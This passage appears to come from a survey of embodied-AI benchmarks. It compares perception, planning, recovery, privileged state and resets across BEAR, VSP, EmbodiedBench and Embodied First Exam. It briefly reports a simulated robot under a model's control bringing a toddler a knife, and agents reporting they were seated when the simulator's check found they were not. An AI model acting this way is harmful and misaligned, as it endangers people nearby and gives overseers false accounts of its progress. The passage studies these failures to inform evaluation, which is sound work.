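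On the episodes, which are a harder test, the total rose by only one with BEAR-Agent, from 14 to 15 out of 35. Multiplying the separate skill scores for the apple example gives 11% with BEAR-Agent, compared with 5% without it, so a much larger improvement might have been expected. A difference of one episode in 35 is well within chance, as are somewhat larger differences. Asking GPT-5 to write out its reasoning lowered its total from 14 to 12, while the same request raised OpenAI o3's from 12 to 15.

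Qi and colleagues also tried BEAR-Agent on robots. In simulation, they added it to MOKA, a system in which GPT-4V selects the points where a robot arm should grasp and place objects. They tested 12 instructions, such as picking up a blue mug or taking hold of a hammer by its handle, with 20 attempts at each, and report an average improvement of 20.17%. With a real robot arm, they report a gain of 23.4% over InternVL3-8B alone across 30 attempts.

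These results suggest that the tools help a model choose the right point on an object, which is useful. But the tasks are short and the model does little in them besides choosing that point, so the results provide little evidence about whether better perception would help a robot complete a longer task.

### VSP: the whole plan and its parts

*VSP*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, works in the opposite direction, starting with complete planning problems and then testing the abilities needed to solve them. The benchmark has about 4,600 questions in four settings. The model has to plan a route through a maze with holes, plan how to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks, judge whether a moving car endangers a player, or work out how to get from one crossroads to another on a map of New York.

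Wu and colleagues added four smaller tasks for the maze and the blocks. The model identifies what is in one position, states how two objects are placed relative to each other, picks the text that matches the whole image, and judges what would happen if a given plan were followed. A program checks the plans the model produces, so any valid solution counts as correct.

The table shows success rates in per cent. The planning rows are simple averages over the levels of difficulty.

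| | Guessing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: one position | 50 | 66 | 72 | 58 |
| Maze: relative position | 25 | 91 | 88 | 67 |
| Maze: matching text | 25 | 96 | 97 | 58 |
| Maze: judging a plan | 50 | 80 | 79 | 74 |
| **Maze: making a plan** | – | 56 | 43 | 38 |
| Blocks: one position | 17 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Blocks: relative position | 25 | 96 | 84 | 90 |
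| Blocks: matching text | 25 | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Blocks: judging a plan | 50 | 76 | 94 | 76 |
| **Blocks: making a plan** | – | 40 | 56 | 30 |

The models were worse at making a plan than at any of the smaller tasks, even with the blocks, where they perceived the scene well. Longer problems were harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 93% of 3×3 mazes but 27% of 8×8 mazes. More steps allow more errors, but the positions in a larger maze are also harder to make out. On the New York map, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a correct route 11% of the time.

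The smaller tasks help explain some differences between models. With the blocks, Gemini 2.0 Flash was at least as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three perception tasks, but Claude was 18 points better at judging plans and 16 points better at making them. But judging a plan is easier than finding one, and none of the smaller tasks requires the model to search for a solution, so a model could do well on all four and still be unable to plan.

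Wu and colleagues then replaced the images with text that gave the position of every object. Results improved on every task, which is good evidence that perception had been a problem. Some of the improvement could also have come from easier reasoning, because the text presents the scene as rows and columns that a model can use directly in its calculations. Gemini still did poorly on tasks that required reasoning.

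Two further experiments cast doubt on whether the smaller tasks measure the skills planning requires. When Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V four examples, its score for relative positions in the maze rose from 27% to 69%, but its planning score rose only from 26% to 29%. GPT-4V had probably misunderstood the question about positions at first, and answering it better barely helped with planning.

The other experiment used LLaVA, an open model, which Wu and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples of each task. Its success at planning routes through mazes rose from 5% to 60%. But it was right only 53% of the time when asked whether a particular square contained a hole, compared with 50% for guessing. LLaVA could probably use the positions of the holes when planning but not report them when asked. A 60% success rate seems high for a model that cannot see the holes, even though some routes may avoid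 them by luck. A researcher who looked only at the separate test of perception would have concluded that the model lacked an ability it needed for planning.

### Comparing the diagnoses

BEAR and VSP both identify perception as a larger problem than reasoning. VSP provides stronger evidence for this because Wu and colleagues changed how the model received the scene and measured the effect on the whole task. In BEAR, Qi and colleagues inferred the causes from GPT-4o's explanations, and their attempt to fix the problem barely changed the episode score. However, BEAR covers far more of what a household robot has to do, while VSP's scenes are mostly grids and blocks that the model can see in full.

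Neither set of results includes models from 2026, but newer benchmarks suggest that locating things precisely is still difficult. *BEAKER* (2026) tested 28 models on work in automated chemistry laboratories, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall. Most models scored much lower when they had to give coordinates than on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models were better at recognising and reasoning about laboratory operations than at identifying exactly where to act. As in BEAR, the answer format may explain part of this gap, since guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions but almost none on coordinates.

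*EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) tested 12 models on 307 tasks that involve exploration, interaction and memory. The strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, failed nearly a third of the tasks. The benchmark reports both the share of tasks completed and the average share of subtasks completed. The first can't be calculated from the second, just as a score for abilities used together can't be calculated from separate scores for each ability.

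## EmbodiedBench: decisions that change what the model sees next

BEAR's recorded episodes continue as if every earlier answer had been right. In a closed-loop test, a wrong turn changes what the model sees next, and the model has to detect and correct the mistake. The test can also require the model to act only to gather information, such as opening a cupboard to check for the cup.

Noticing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose a model succeeds at each of k steps with probability p, notices a failed step with probability d and can then retry it once. If these chances are independent, it completes the task with probability

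S = (p + (1 − p) × d × p)ᵏ.

In the earlier example of six steps with p at 80%, a model that never notices a failure completes 26% of its tasks. A model that notices half of its failures completes 46%, and one that notices all of them completes 78%. Two models with the same single-step score could therefore differ threefold in how many tasks they complete. Retrying helps less when a failure does lasting damage, such as when a robot breaks an egg it was supposed to pick up.

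### Four environments

EmbodiedBench, which Yang and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,128 closed-loop tasks in four simulated environments.

| Environment | Tasks | What the model can do | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 171 to 298 household actions, such as "find an apple" | 30 |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 70 household actions, such as "navigate to the sofa" | 30 |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | Eight movements: short steps, quarter turns and camera tilts | 20 |
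| EB-Manipulation | 228 | Seven numbers that set the position, rotation and grip of a robot arm | 15 |

The two household environments use high-level actions. In EB-ALFRED, the "find" action takes the robot straight to any object in the scene. EB-Habitat lets the robot go only to furniture and other places that hold things, so it may have to visit several to find a spoon.

The other two environments use low-level actions. In EB-Navigation, the robot has to get as close as possible to a named object, using the camera image and messages about blocked moves. In EB-Manipulation, the model chooses a series of positions for the gripper, and other software plans the arm's path between them.

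Yang and colleagues divided the tasks into six subsets. A basic task might be to put washed lettuce in the refrigerator. The common-sense version describes the lettuce as a leafy green vegetable and the refrigerator as a container that keeps it fresh, and the complex-instruction version places the request among other remarks. Two more subsets identify objects by their appearance or location. The last contains long tasks, which take more than 15 steps in EB-ALFRED. (EB-Navigation has no location subset, and EB-Manipulation has no long tasks.) Every task still requires the whole decision, unlike a question in an isolated ability test. A model can therefore fail an "appearance" task because it planned badly.

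### The planning cycle

The model receives the instruction, the current image, the available actions, worked examples, and a record of its earlier actions and the simulator's messages about them. It then describes the image, reflects on what has happened so far, reasons about how to reach the goal, writes a plan in words and converts the plan into executable actions. The simulator carries these out in order. If an action is invalid or the plan ends before the task is complete, the model plans again from the new situation. A run ends early if the model makes more than ten invalid actions or submits an empty plan.

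In EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation, GPT-4o chose most of its actions without seeing the result of the previous one, because one plan can contain many actions. It averaged 16.3 actions per task in EB-ALFRED but planned only 4.4 times. In EB-Manipulation, it averaged 12.9 actions and planned 2.6 times.

The cycle also gives the model a hint that a real robot would lack. A run ends as soon as the task is complete, so a request for another plan means the task is unfinished. In one manipulation task, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to stack "the front star" on a cylinder. It first described the correct star as a grey gear and moved a yellow star instead. When it had to plan again, it described the correct star as a grey star and completed the task. Without the hint, a robot might have stopped after the first attempt.

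A second look doesn't always help. In a failed run, a model described the object at one spot on the table as a magenta cylinder, then as a pink star and finally as a blue container. Each time, it wrote a sensible plan based on that description.

### One household task, step by step

In an EB-Habitat task, the open model InternVL2.5-78B needed three plans to take a spoon and a sponge to the brown table and a cleanser to the black table.

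1. **Actions 1 to 6.** The first image showed a kitchen, and the model noted that none of the three objects was in view. It went to the left counter to look for the spoon, and delivered the spoon to the brown table. It then tried to pick up the sponge from the TV stand, but the sponge was not there.
2. **Actions 7 to 12.** The model noted that the spoon was in place and that the last attempt had failed. It found the sponge elsewhere and delivered it. It then tried to pick up the cleanser from the TV stand, which failed for the same reason.
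3. **Actions 13 to 16.** The model located the cleanser and took it to the black table, which completed the task.

The model searched, detected two failures and recovered from both. A static question set could have tested whether it would choose a sensible first step, such as "look on the left counter", but not whether it could carry out the search and recover from failures along the way.

Judging by the model's descriptions, the images contributed little to the recovery. After the first failure, it described a blue carpet, a can and a small object on the floor. After the second, it described a dark floor, a black wall and a can. Neither description mentions the missing sponge or cleanser. The model detected the failure from the simulator's text feedback, which stated that the object was not near the robot.

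### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues tested 19 models in 2025. In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the same four environments, with and without extra software tools. The table gives some of the success rates without tools, in per cent.

| Model | Tested | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
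|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO | 2025 | 40.0 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | 62 | 57 | 57 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2026 | 82 | 67 | 55 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 81 | 67 | 62 | 37 |
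| Qwen3.5-35B | 2026 | 24 | 11 | 39 | 15 |

In 2025, the models did fairly well on household tasks and poorly on manipulation, where the best result was GPT-4o's 28.9%. In EB-Habitat, the best models did worse when the instruction identified objects by their location than they did on long tasks, although Yang and colleagues concluded that long tasks were the hardest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% on basic tasks, 58% on long tasks and 38% on location tasks. GPT-4o scored 64% on long tasks and 36% on location tasks.

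Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o's reported score on EB-ALFRED was 8 points lower in 2026 than in 2025. *RoboAgent* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 67.7% on the same benchmark, while Zhou and colleagues list it at 82%. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead of GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED but only 6 points ahead on manipulation.

Models released since then do better at manipulation, although the evidence comes from other tests. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new set. On 182 manipulation tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 47.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 44.0% and OpenAI's Astra 41.8%. On 40 household tasks from ALFRED and a related collection, Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and Astra 29. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in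 185 of 240 manipulation runs (77%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. The gap between Astra's two manipulation results suggests that the choice of tasks and setup matters a great deal, so neither figure can simply replace the 28.9%.

### Removing the images

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without images, the same kind of test that DriveBench used for driving questions. The success rates are again percentages.

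| | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with images | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o, without | 58.0 | 56.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with images | 24.0 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without | 31.3 | 36.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

Yang and colleagues report that removing images cuts success on low-level tasks by 40% to 70% in relative terms. This matches GPT-4o's results, where the success rate fell by 70% in navigation and 44% in manipulation. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 75% in navigation. It did slightly better in manipulation without images, but the difference is only about four tasks out of 228 and probably means little.

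On the household tasks, the images made almost no difference to GPT-4o's average scores. GPT-4o-mini completed 22 more of the 300 EB-ALFRED tasks without images than with them. The images may have distracted it, although a gap this large is close to the most that chance would plausibly produce.

Without images, GPT-4o's average in EB-Habitat fell by only 3 points, but its score on long tasks fell from 64% to 36%. Small gains on other subsets partly offset that loss in the average. In EB-Navigation, GPT-4o's score on long tasks, where the target is out of view at the start, fell from 55% to zero.

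GPT-4o completed more tasks in the appearance subsets without images than with them, by three out of 50 in each of EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat. This is surprising because these tasks identify objects by features such as colour and shape, so they ought to depend on sight more than the others. Gains this small could be chance, but they are no evidence that the images helped.

### How text can replace sight

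The EB-ALFRED prompt contains much of the information that a model would otherwise have to get from an image. Its list of actions names the objects in the scene, so if the list includes "find a Tomato", there is a tomato. The "find" action then takes the robot to the tomato, so the model doesn't have to locate it.

In one successful run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to slice a tomato, heat it in the microwave and put it in the sink. After an invalid first action, it wrote a 20-action plan that began with finding and picking up a knife and completed the task. It described cabinets, a stove, two copper-coloured pots and a microwave in the image, but no knife, tomato or sink. The plan could still be right because the order of steps follows from general knowledge. For long tasks, the prompt also included a worked example in which a robot slices an apple and heats it in a microwave.

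These examples mattered more than the images. On the basic EB-ALFRED tasks, GPT-4o scored 64% with images and 62% without them, but success fell to around 40% without any examples.

The simulator's messages also give the model information it would otherwise have to get from the images. For example, the model might read that the robot can't pick something up because it is already holding another object. Removing the messages lowered GPT-4o's success on basic EB-ALFRED tasks by 10% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 8%. *VisGym* (2026) found a similar dependence in four visual puzzles, including mazes and a sliding-block task. Without messages such as a report of hitting a wall, every model's average score fell, even though the images still showed whether the move had worked.

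Messages also let a model search without images. In EB-Habitat, it can go to the counter, try to pick up the spoon and move on to the sofa if the simulator reports that no spoon is near. This works for one object but uses up steps, and more than ten invalid actions end the run. That would explain why GPT-4o lost so much on long tasks, which often involve several objects.

Text can even describe what objects look like. One EB-Habitat instruction is to move a small red object with a green top to a large grey piece of furniture with a backrest. The action list includes a strawberry and a sofa, so a model can make a good guess from the words alone.

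Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the level of the actions, with low-level tasks depending on sight and high-level tasks depending more on text. But what the text supplies may matter more. In EB-Navigation, the text doesn't include the target's position. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) reports a navigation test in which some agents received the goal's distance and direction as numbers and no image. Qwen3.5-27B reached the goal in about 45% of familiar episodes this way, although images with depth information worked better. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B reached it in only 7%, so a model also has to be able to use the numbers.

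The EB-Manipulation prompt also gives the coordinates of every object on the table, labelled "object 1", "object 2" and so on, and the image has numbered boxes around the same objects. The model only has to recognise which number belongs to the star, rather than estimate where the star is. When Yang and colleagues removed the boxes from the images, GPT-4o's success on basic tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%.

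Without an image, a model can't tell from the coordinates which object is the star, but it could identify some other objects by their height. In the worked examples, the toy that the robot drops shaped blocks into is always much taller than everything else, and the sponge sits a little higher than the areas it has to wipe. This may be one reason GPT-4o still completed 16.2% of the manipulation tasks without images.

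A success rate on EB-ALFRED therefore mostly measures whether a model can plan with objects that someone else has already named and located, and is poor evidence that the model can perceive a kitchen. Such planning is useful, and a real robot with a good map of the house could supply the same information. But a developer whose robot has only a camera would need a different test.

The removal results don't show whether the images were unnecessary or the models couldn't use them. Yang and colleagues suggest that household agents need better methods for using visual input, which assumes that better use of the images would raise the scores. Testing people with and without the images would help distinguish these explanations. The removal test covers only two models, both from 2024, and a stronger model might gain more from seeing the scene.

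### Perception tools whose output goes unused

Better software could handle perception for a model that does it poorly. Zhou and colleagues collected 112 tools, some of which detect objects, outline them or estimate depth, while others store past observations, plan or control movements. With these tools, average success across the eight models rose by 31 percentage points in EB-ALFRED, 36 in EB-Navigation, 14 in EB-Habitat and 7 in EB-Manipulation.

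Zhou and colleagues then sorted the remaining errors into five kinds. The most common in the household environments was ignoring a tool's output, which accounted for 47% of the error cases in EB-ALFRED and 43% in EB-Habitat. For example, a detector might locate the mug on the shelf, but the agent searches the cabinets anyway. A perception score wouldn't capture this error, because the agent already has the mug's location in text. In navigation and manipulation, models more often failed to call a tool they needed.

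These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't mean that models ignore nearly half of what tools return. They also cover all kinds of tools, including those used for more than perception.

A separate 100-example test measured the same weakness more directly. The models first had to write a valid request to a tool, which they did at least 94% of the time. They then received the tool's output and had to choose the next action. GPT-5 chose the reference action in 74% of cases, Qwen3-VL-32B in 49% and Qwen3-VL-8B in 4%. Some other choices may have been reasonable, since the reference came from one expert's run.

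The 4% is hard to reconcile with the main results, because Qwen3-VL-8B's success in EB-ALFRED rose from 20% to 72% with tools. The tools may have made some of the decisions for the models. The EB-ALFRED prompt offers an "action advisor", and in EB-Manipulation the surrounding software could skip the model's second response and repair the plan with fixed rules. It is also suspicious that six of the eight models, which scored between 28% and 66% on EB-ALFRED's complex instructions without tools, all scored exactly 88% with them. The gains therefore can't be attributed to better perception.

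### Recovery in newer models

Huang and colleagues recorded what agents did after something went wrong. In one ALFRED task, the agent had to clean a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned the soap and placed it in "Bathtub", which was a valid action, but finished with only one of three goal conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same at first, then corrected this by picking the soap up again and putting it in "BathtubBasin", which met all three.

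The mistake is partly about the simulator's vocabulary, since most people would say the soap was in the bath either way. The failures are clearer in eight tasks that required a simulated body to sit down, where no model succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each approached a couch, gave the command to sit, reported being seated and stopped, but the simulator's check found that they were not seated.

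Repairing a failed command is also much easier than completing the task. In 65 of 100 attempts at a sequence of five manipulation goals, the program the model wrote to control the robot had at least one error. The model later ran code without an error in 62 of those 65 attempts, but completed the whole sequence in only three. Counting corrected commands as recovery would therefore give a near-perfect score.

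Huang and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that static questions don't measure these abilities. On questions about spatial relations, Qwen-Max scored 68.9% and Astra 69.4%. On 157 planning tasks, most of them interactive, Qwen-Max completed 36.9% and Astra 80.3%. The two sets differ in content as well as format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the closed loop. Still, anyone who saw only the spatial scores would have expected the two models to perform about equally.

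Reviews of navigation tests describe the same weakness in stronger models. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), two evaluations found that GPT-6-Astra matched or beat earlier methods using ordinary camera images, but still had trouble turning correct local judgments into a reliable route and deciding when to stop.

Searching for information is difficult as well. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests agents that must act at a laboratory bench to get information. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate of seven models on its 35 tasks, at 41.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 35.7%.

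### A chain or a cycle

Unlike closed-loop tests, PCA-Bench scores a single pass from image to action. It cites the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster, but his perception-action cycle is a loop in which an action changes the environment, the senses register the change, and what they register shapes the next action. Fuster also described connections within the brain that run back from the areas that organise action to those that process perception.

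The philosopher Susan Hurley made a more general objection in *Consciousness in Action* (1998). She called the usual picture of the mind a "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling. In this picture, information flows one way, from perception to thought to action. Hurley argued that perception and action depend on each other much more closely. For example, people who try to move a paralysed eye may see the scene jump, although the image on the retina has not changed. What they perceive seems to depend partly on the movement they intended.

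A run in EB-Navigation shows the simpler form of this dependence. GPT-4o was approaching a pot on a kitchen counter when obstacles blocked its way to the left. It kept moving and lost sight of the pot, then turned, which was the right response because it brought the pot back into view. A grader who scored only the moment before the turn would find no pot in the model's description, because the model's own movement had taken the pot out of view.

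In EmbodiedBench, the model's actions change what it sees next, which restores one part of the cycle between perception and action. A defender of the sandwich model can accept this. Hurley's deeper objection was that action also shapes perception inside the agent. EmbodiedBench doesn't answer that objection, because the model still describes, reasons and acts in a fixed order within each planning step, and we can't tell from a success rate whether action shapes perception inside the model.

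Scoring decisions by the perception-cognition-action chain can be valid even if the chain doesn't describe how a model produces them. A driving examiner can mark a learner separately for observation, judgment and control without a theory of the brain. Similarly, PCA-Bench's three scores make sense for a single step, however the model arrived at its response.

The reply is weaker when researchers use the scores for error localisation, because saying where an error arose is a claim about its cause. Yang and colleagues assigned each error in 110 of GPT-4o's failed runs to a stage of the planning cycle. In EB-ALFRED, they classed 55% as planning errors, 41% as reasoning errors and only 4% as perception errors. The low perception figure fits the finding that EB-ALFRED's tasks hardly require sight. In EB-Manipulation, 33% were perception errors. But when each action affects what the model sees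 next, an error may begin at an earlier stage than the one where it appears. If GPT-4o had given up after losing sight of the pot, a grader could have blamed its perception, its decision to stop or the earlier moves that took the pot out of view. To find out which one mattered, a researcher would have to return the robot to an earlier point, correct one thing and run the rest again.

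## Embodied First Exam: the same tasks with and without exact knowledge of the scene

When a robot arm misses a pot, the model may have estimated the pot's position wrongly, or estimated it correctly but moved the arm badly. One way to find out is to repeat the task and give the model the pot's exact position. If it succeeds, the position estimate was probably the problem. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran this experiment on 391 simulated tasks.

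The exam, released in November 2026, has 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, including single arms, humanoids, drones and a wheeled car. Wang and colleagues adapted 745 from earlier benchmarks and wrote the other 411. The tasks include untying a knot, turning the page of a book, playing badminton and rearranging a room to match a picture.

The exam tests coding agents, which are language models in a harness that lets them write and run programs. The agent gets access to the robot's controls and decides how to use them, whereas EmbodiedBench prescribes the form of the model's actions. It can send a few movements at a time and look at the result, write a program that computes the movements, or train a separate neural network to control the robot.

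In one task, Gemini 4 Argon had to move a white mug to the centre of a table. It calculated the mug's position from three depth cameras and found that the mug was 9 cm across, wider than the gripper could open. It therefore gripped the rim, with one finger inside the mug, and completed the task in about half an hour.

Agents already solve many of the 1,156 tasks, so Wang and colleagues report results on a core set of 456 hard ones. They left out most of the tasks they judged easy or that GPT-6 Luna solved in a trial run. Success rates are therefore lower on the core set than on the whole exam. The selection may also put GPT-6 Astra at a disadvantage, because it belongs to the same family as Luna and the two may well solve similar tasks.

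### Three settings for one task

A task can have up to three versions, which differ in what the agent knows and whether it can start again.

| | Standard | Realtime | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the scene | Camera and depth images, joint readings | Same as Standard | The full state of the simulator |
| While the agent reasons | The simulation waits | The simulation keeps running | The agent runs the simulation itself |
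| Resets | None, or a small number set by the task | Same as Standard | Unlimited |
| What counts | The live attempt | The live attempt | Usually a recorded series of movements that the agent submits |

All versions of a task have the same starting scene, success rule and time limit. A program that the agent cannot change checks the result.

The Privileged setting lets the agent practise. In one task, a robot has to carry three sheets of plywood from a garden into a corridor. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote separate programs for grasping the sheets, opening the door and carrying the sheets. It tested each program in its own copy of the simulator and reset the scene if the robot fell. Its final recording passed after 72 minutes. In the Standard setting, the model used the robot to pick up two of the sheets, then drove it backwards and sideways without checking the camera images. The robot hit a kerb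 and tipped over.

An earlier contest shows why the same agents should take both versions. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 2025 results for separate Standard and Privileged tracks, which different teams entered. On the held-out test, the best Standard entry completed 12.4% of tasks in full and the best Privileged entry 5.2%. The Privileged track's extra information is unlikely to have made the tasks harder, so the gap probably reflects differences between the teams' systems.

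### From 77% to 30%

Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on the core set, with one attempt at each version of a task. The table gives the five best agents' success rates in per cent.

| Model | Standard (456 tasks) | Privileged (391 tasks) | Realtime (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6 | 77.5 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1 | 42.7 | 9.3 |
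| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 37.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 23.8 | 1.9 |

The other 65 core tasks, most of them about safety, have no Privileged version. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of them, which raised its Standard average. On the 391 tasks with both versions, it solved 77% in the Privileged setting and 30% in the Standard setting. Of those 391, it solved 191 only in the Privileged setting and four only in the Standard setting.

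The 54 tasks with a Realtime version were harder when the simulation kept running. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of them in the Standard setting and 17 in Realtime. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. A drop of six tasks could be partly chance for any one agent, but all three did worse.

In Realtime, the world changes while the model reasons, and the robot holds its last position if it runs out of commands. Agents mostly dealt with this by writing a program that could react without them. They used programs in 97% of sampled Realtime attempts, whereas in 61% of sampled Standard attempts they sent commands directly and looked at the result before sending more.

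GPT-6 Astra, for example, won a badminton match 11–4 by writing a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Whenever play paused, the model read the program's records and improved it. The program handled everything from perception to action during the rallies, so the result measures how well GPT-6 Astra could design and repair such a program, not how well it could choose each stroke from what it saw.

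In a simulated football match, agents did best when they trained a neural network to control the robots. One version of the task came with a graphics processor and training software. In the Standard and Realtime settings, agents trained a network in 17 of 20 attempts at this version and won four matches, all with trained networks. In 20 attempts at the version without these tools, they trained no networks and lost or drew every match. The instructions for the version with the tools also included an example of how to train a walking robot, which may have helped.

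### Adding object states and resets separately

The drop from 77% to 30% could have several causes, because the Standard setting removes several things at once. Wang and colleagues therefore ran GPT-6 Astra again with two of them restored: a function that returns the exact state of every object in the scene, and unlimited resets with the option to save a moment in the simulation and return to it. Each run covered the same 391 tasks.

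| | Usual resets | Unlimited resets and saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% | 53% |
| Sensors and exact object states | 45% | 68% |

The baseline is 28% instead of 30% because 50 of the tasks ran in Realtime, the default for tasks in which timing is essential.

From a baseline of 28%, exact object states alone raised the agent's success rate by 17 points, and unlimited resets alone raised it by 25. With both, the agent reached 68%, just under the 70% that the two separate gains would give if added together. Each helped almost as much when the agent already had the other, with exact states adding 15 points and resets adding 23.

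If exact states had helped only with tasks that resets could also solve, the combined result would have stayed at about 53%. So the two additions must have solved substantially different problems. But the averages don't show that every task had only one problem, because tasks that needed both additions could be offset by tasks for which either one was enough.

The gains are much larger than the variation Wang and colleagues found in another run with neither addition, in which the agent solved 31% of the tasks. That run only roughly repeated the baseline, because they no longer told the agent when it had succeeded, so it had to decide for itself when to stop. A difference of two or three points between runs, such as 17 versus 15, may well be chance.

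Even with both additions, GPT-6 Astra scored 9 points below its Privileged result. The Privileged setting also lets an agent advance the simulation one small step at a time and use ready-made functions for planning movements. In one task with bottles, GPT-6 Astra read the task's source code, used these functions to plan the grasps and submitted its answer after five minutes. In the Standard setting, it finished the same task about 30 seconds before the time limit.

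The pattern was different on the 50 Realtime tasks, where resets helped much more than exact states. Success rose from 30% to 38% with exact states, to 64% with resets and to 80% with both. Knowing where a ball is at one moment helps less if it has moved by the time the robot responds, while resets let the agent practice and adjust its timing. With only 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the size of these effects is less certain.

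### What exact object states leave out

The added function returns each object's position, orientation, size and speed, and how far doors and drawers are open. It doesn't return the goal area, whether the agent has succeeded, or which objects are hazardous. The experiment therefore tests the effect of knowing object states, which is only part of perception.

The agent still has to work out which object the instruction refers to and what a picture of the goal shows. It has to judge things that positions and sizes don't describe, such as whether a plate is clean. It also has to decide when to call the function and how to use the result. GPT-6 Astra did call the function, but a wrong decision afterward would still count as a failure.

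In other respects, exact states provide more than perfect vision would. A camera can't show a bottle inside a closed fridge, and a single image doesn't give the exact speed of a ball. The function also saves the agent from estimating positions from depth images, which leaves more time for the rest of the task. The gain of 17 points could therefore be higher or lower than the gain from better vision.

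Two attempts at packing a lunch box suggest that exact states would fix some failures but not others. Gemini 4 Argon packed four foods and then opened a tall, dark cabinet that it had mistaken for the fridge. A list of objects with their positions would probably have prevented this. GPT-6 Astra packed the same four foods, but the robot tipped over while driving to the fridge. Knowing the fridge's exact position would probably have made little difference to the fall.

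Exact states helped most with tasks where the scene was hard to measure from the cameras, including household tasks and those with a picture as the goal. They made little difference in athletic tasks for humanoids or tasks for robotic hands.

These results are more mixed than BEAR's, where most of GPT-4o's classified errors were in perception. GPT-6 Astra still failed 55% of the tasks when it had exact object states and only the usual resets. The models and tasks differ too much to say that either diagnosis is wrong, but better estimates of object positions would clearly not have been enough to prevent these failures.

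Other comparisons between written scenarios and robot control change more than the information the agent has. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, each presented both as a written scenario and as a simulation in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

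The scenarios were meant to bring out failures, so such rates aren't typical. The comparison gives good reason not to rely on written tests of safety, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from perception, because a written scenario removes the need to control a robot as well as to interpret images. Wang and colleagues' experiment better isolates the effect of perception because the agent with exact states still had to control the robot.

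### What resets change

Resets helped more, but they don't isolate one part of a decision either, because they let the agent both undo a bad movement and learn about the scene by experiment.

In one task, a humanoid has to head a ball ten times in a row, and the agent has five resets. Claude Opus 5.5 spent its first attempts watching the ball while the robot stood still. It then calculated the ball's flight and timed a push of the robot's legs to meet the ball. From the third attempt on, the robot always made the first header, and in the final attempt it made four. Here the resets gave the agent information it could use to plan.

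In the run with unlimited resets, GPT-6 Astra relied heavily on retrying. Only 14% of its 206 successes came in the first episode, before any reset. This first-episode success rate, about 7% of the 391 tasks, is much lower than its success rate without unlimited resets, so the agent probably used early episodes for practice. In 66% of its successes, the final episode began from a saved state.

Saved states help so much because the agent can keep the part that worked. Suppose a task has k stages and the agent succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. If it has to start from the beginning after every failure, it needs on average

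1 / pᵏ

runs to get through all the stages once. If it can save its progress after each stage, it needs on average

k / p

attempts at single stages. With six stages and a 50% chance at each, that is 64 runs without saved states, or 12 attempts at single stages with them.

Success with saved states is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than success on a first attempt. It shows that the agent could find a series of movements that worked in one scene, but a real robot has no saved states to return to.

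Each reset also restores exactly the same scene, so an agent can fit its movements to that arrangement of objects. We therefore can't tell from Wang and colleagues' experiment how much of what GPT-6 Astra learned from resets would have carried over to a new scene. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) lets models practice with a simulated humanoid, then scores them on new scenes.

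### Stage graphs

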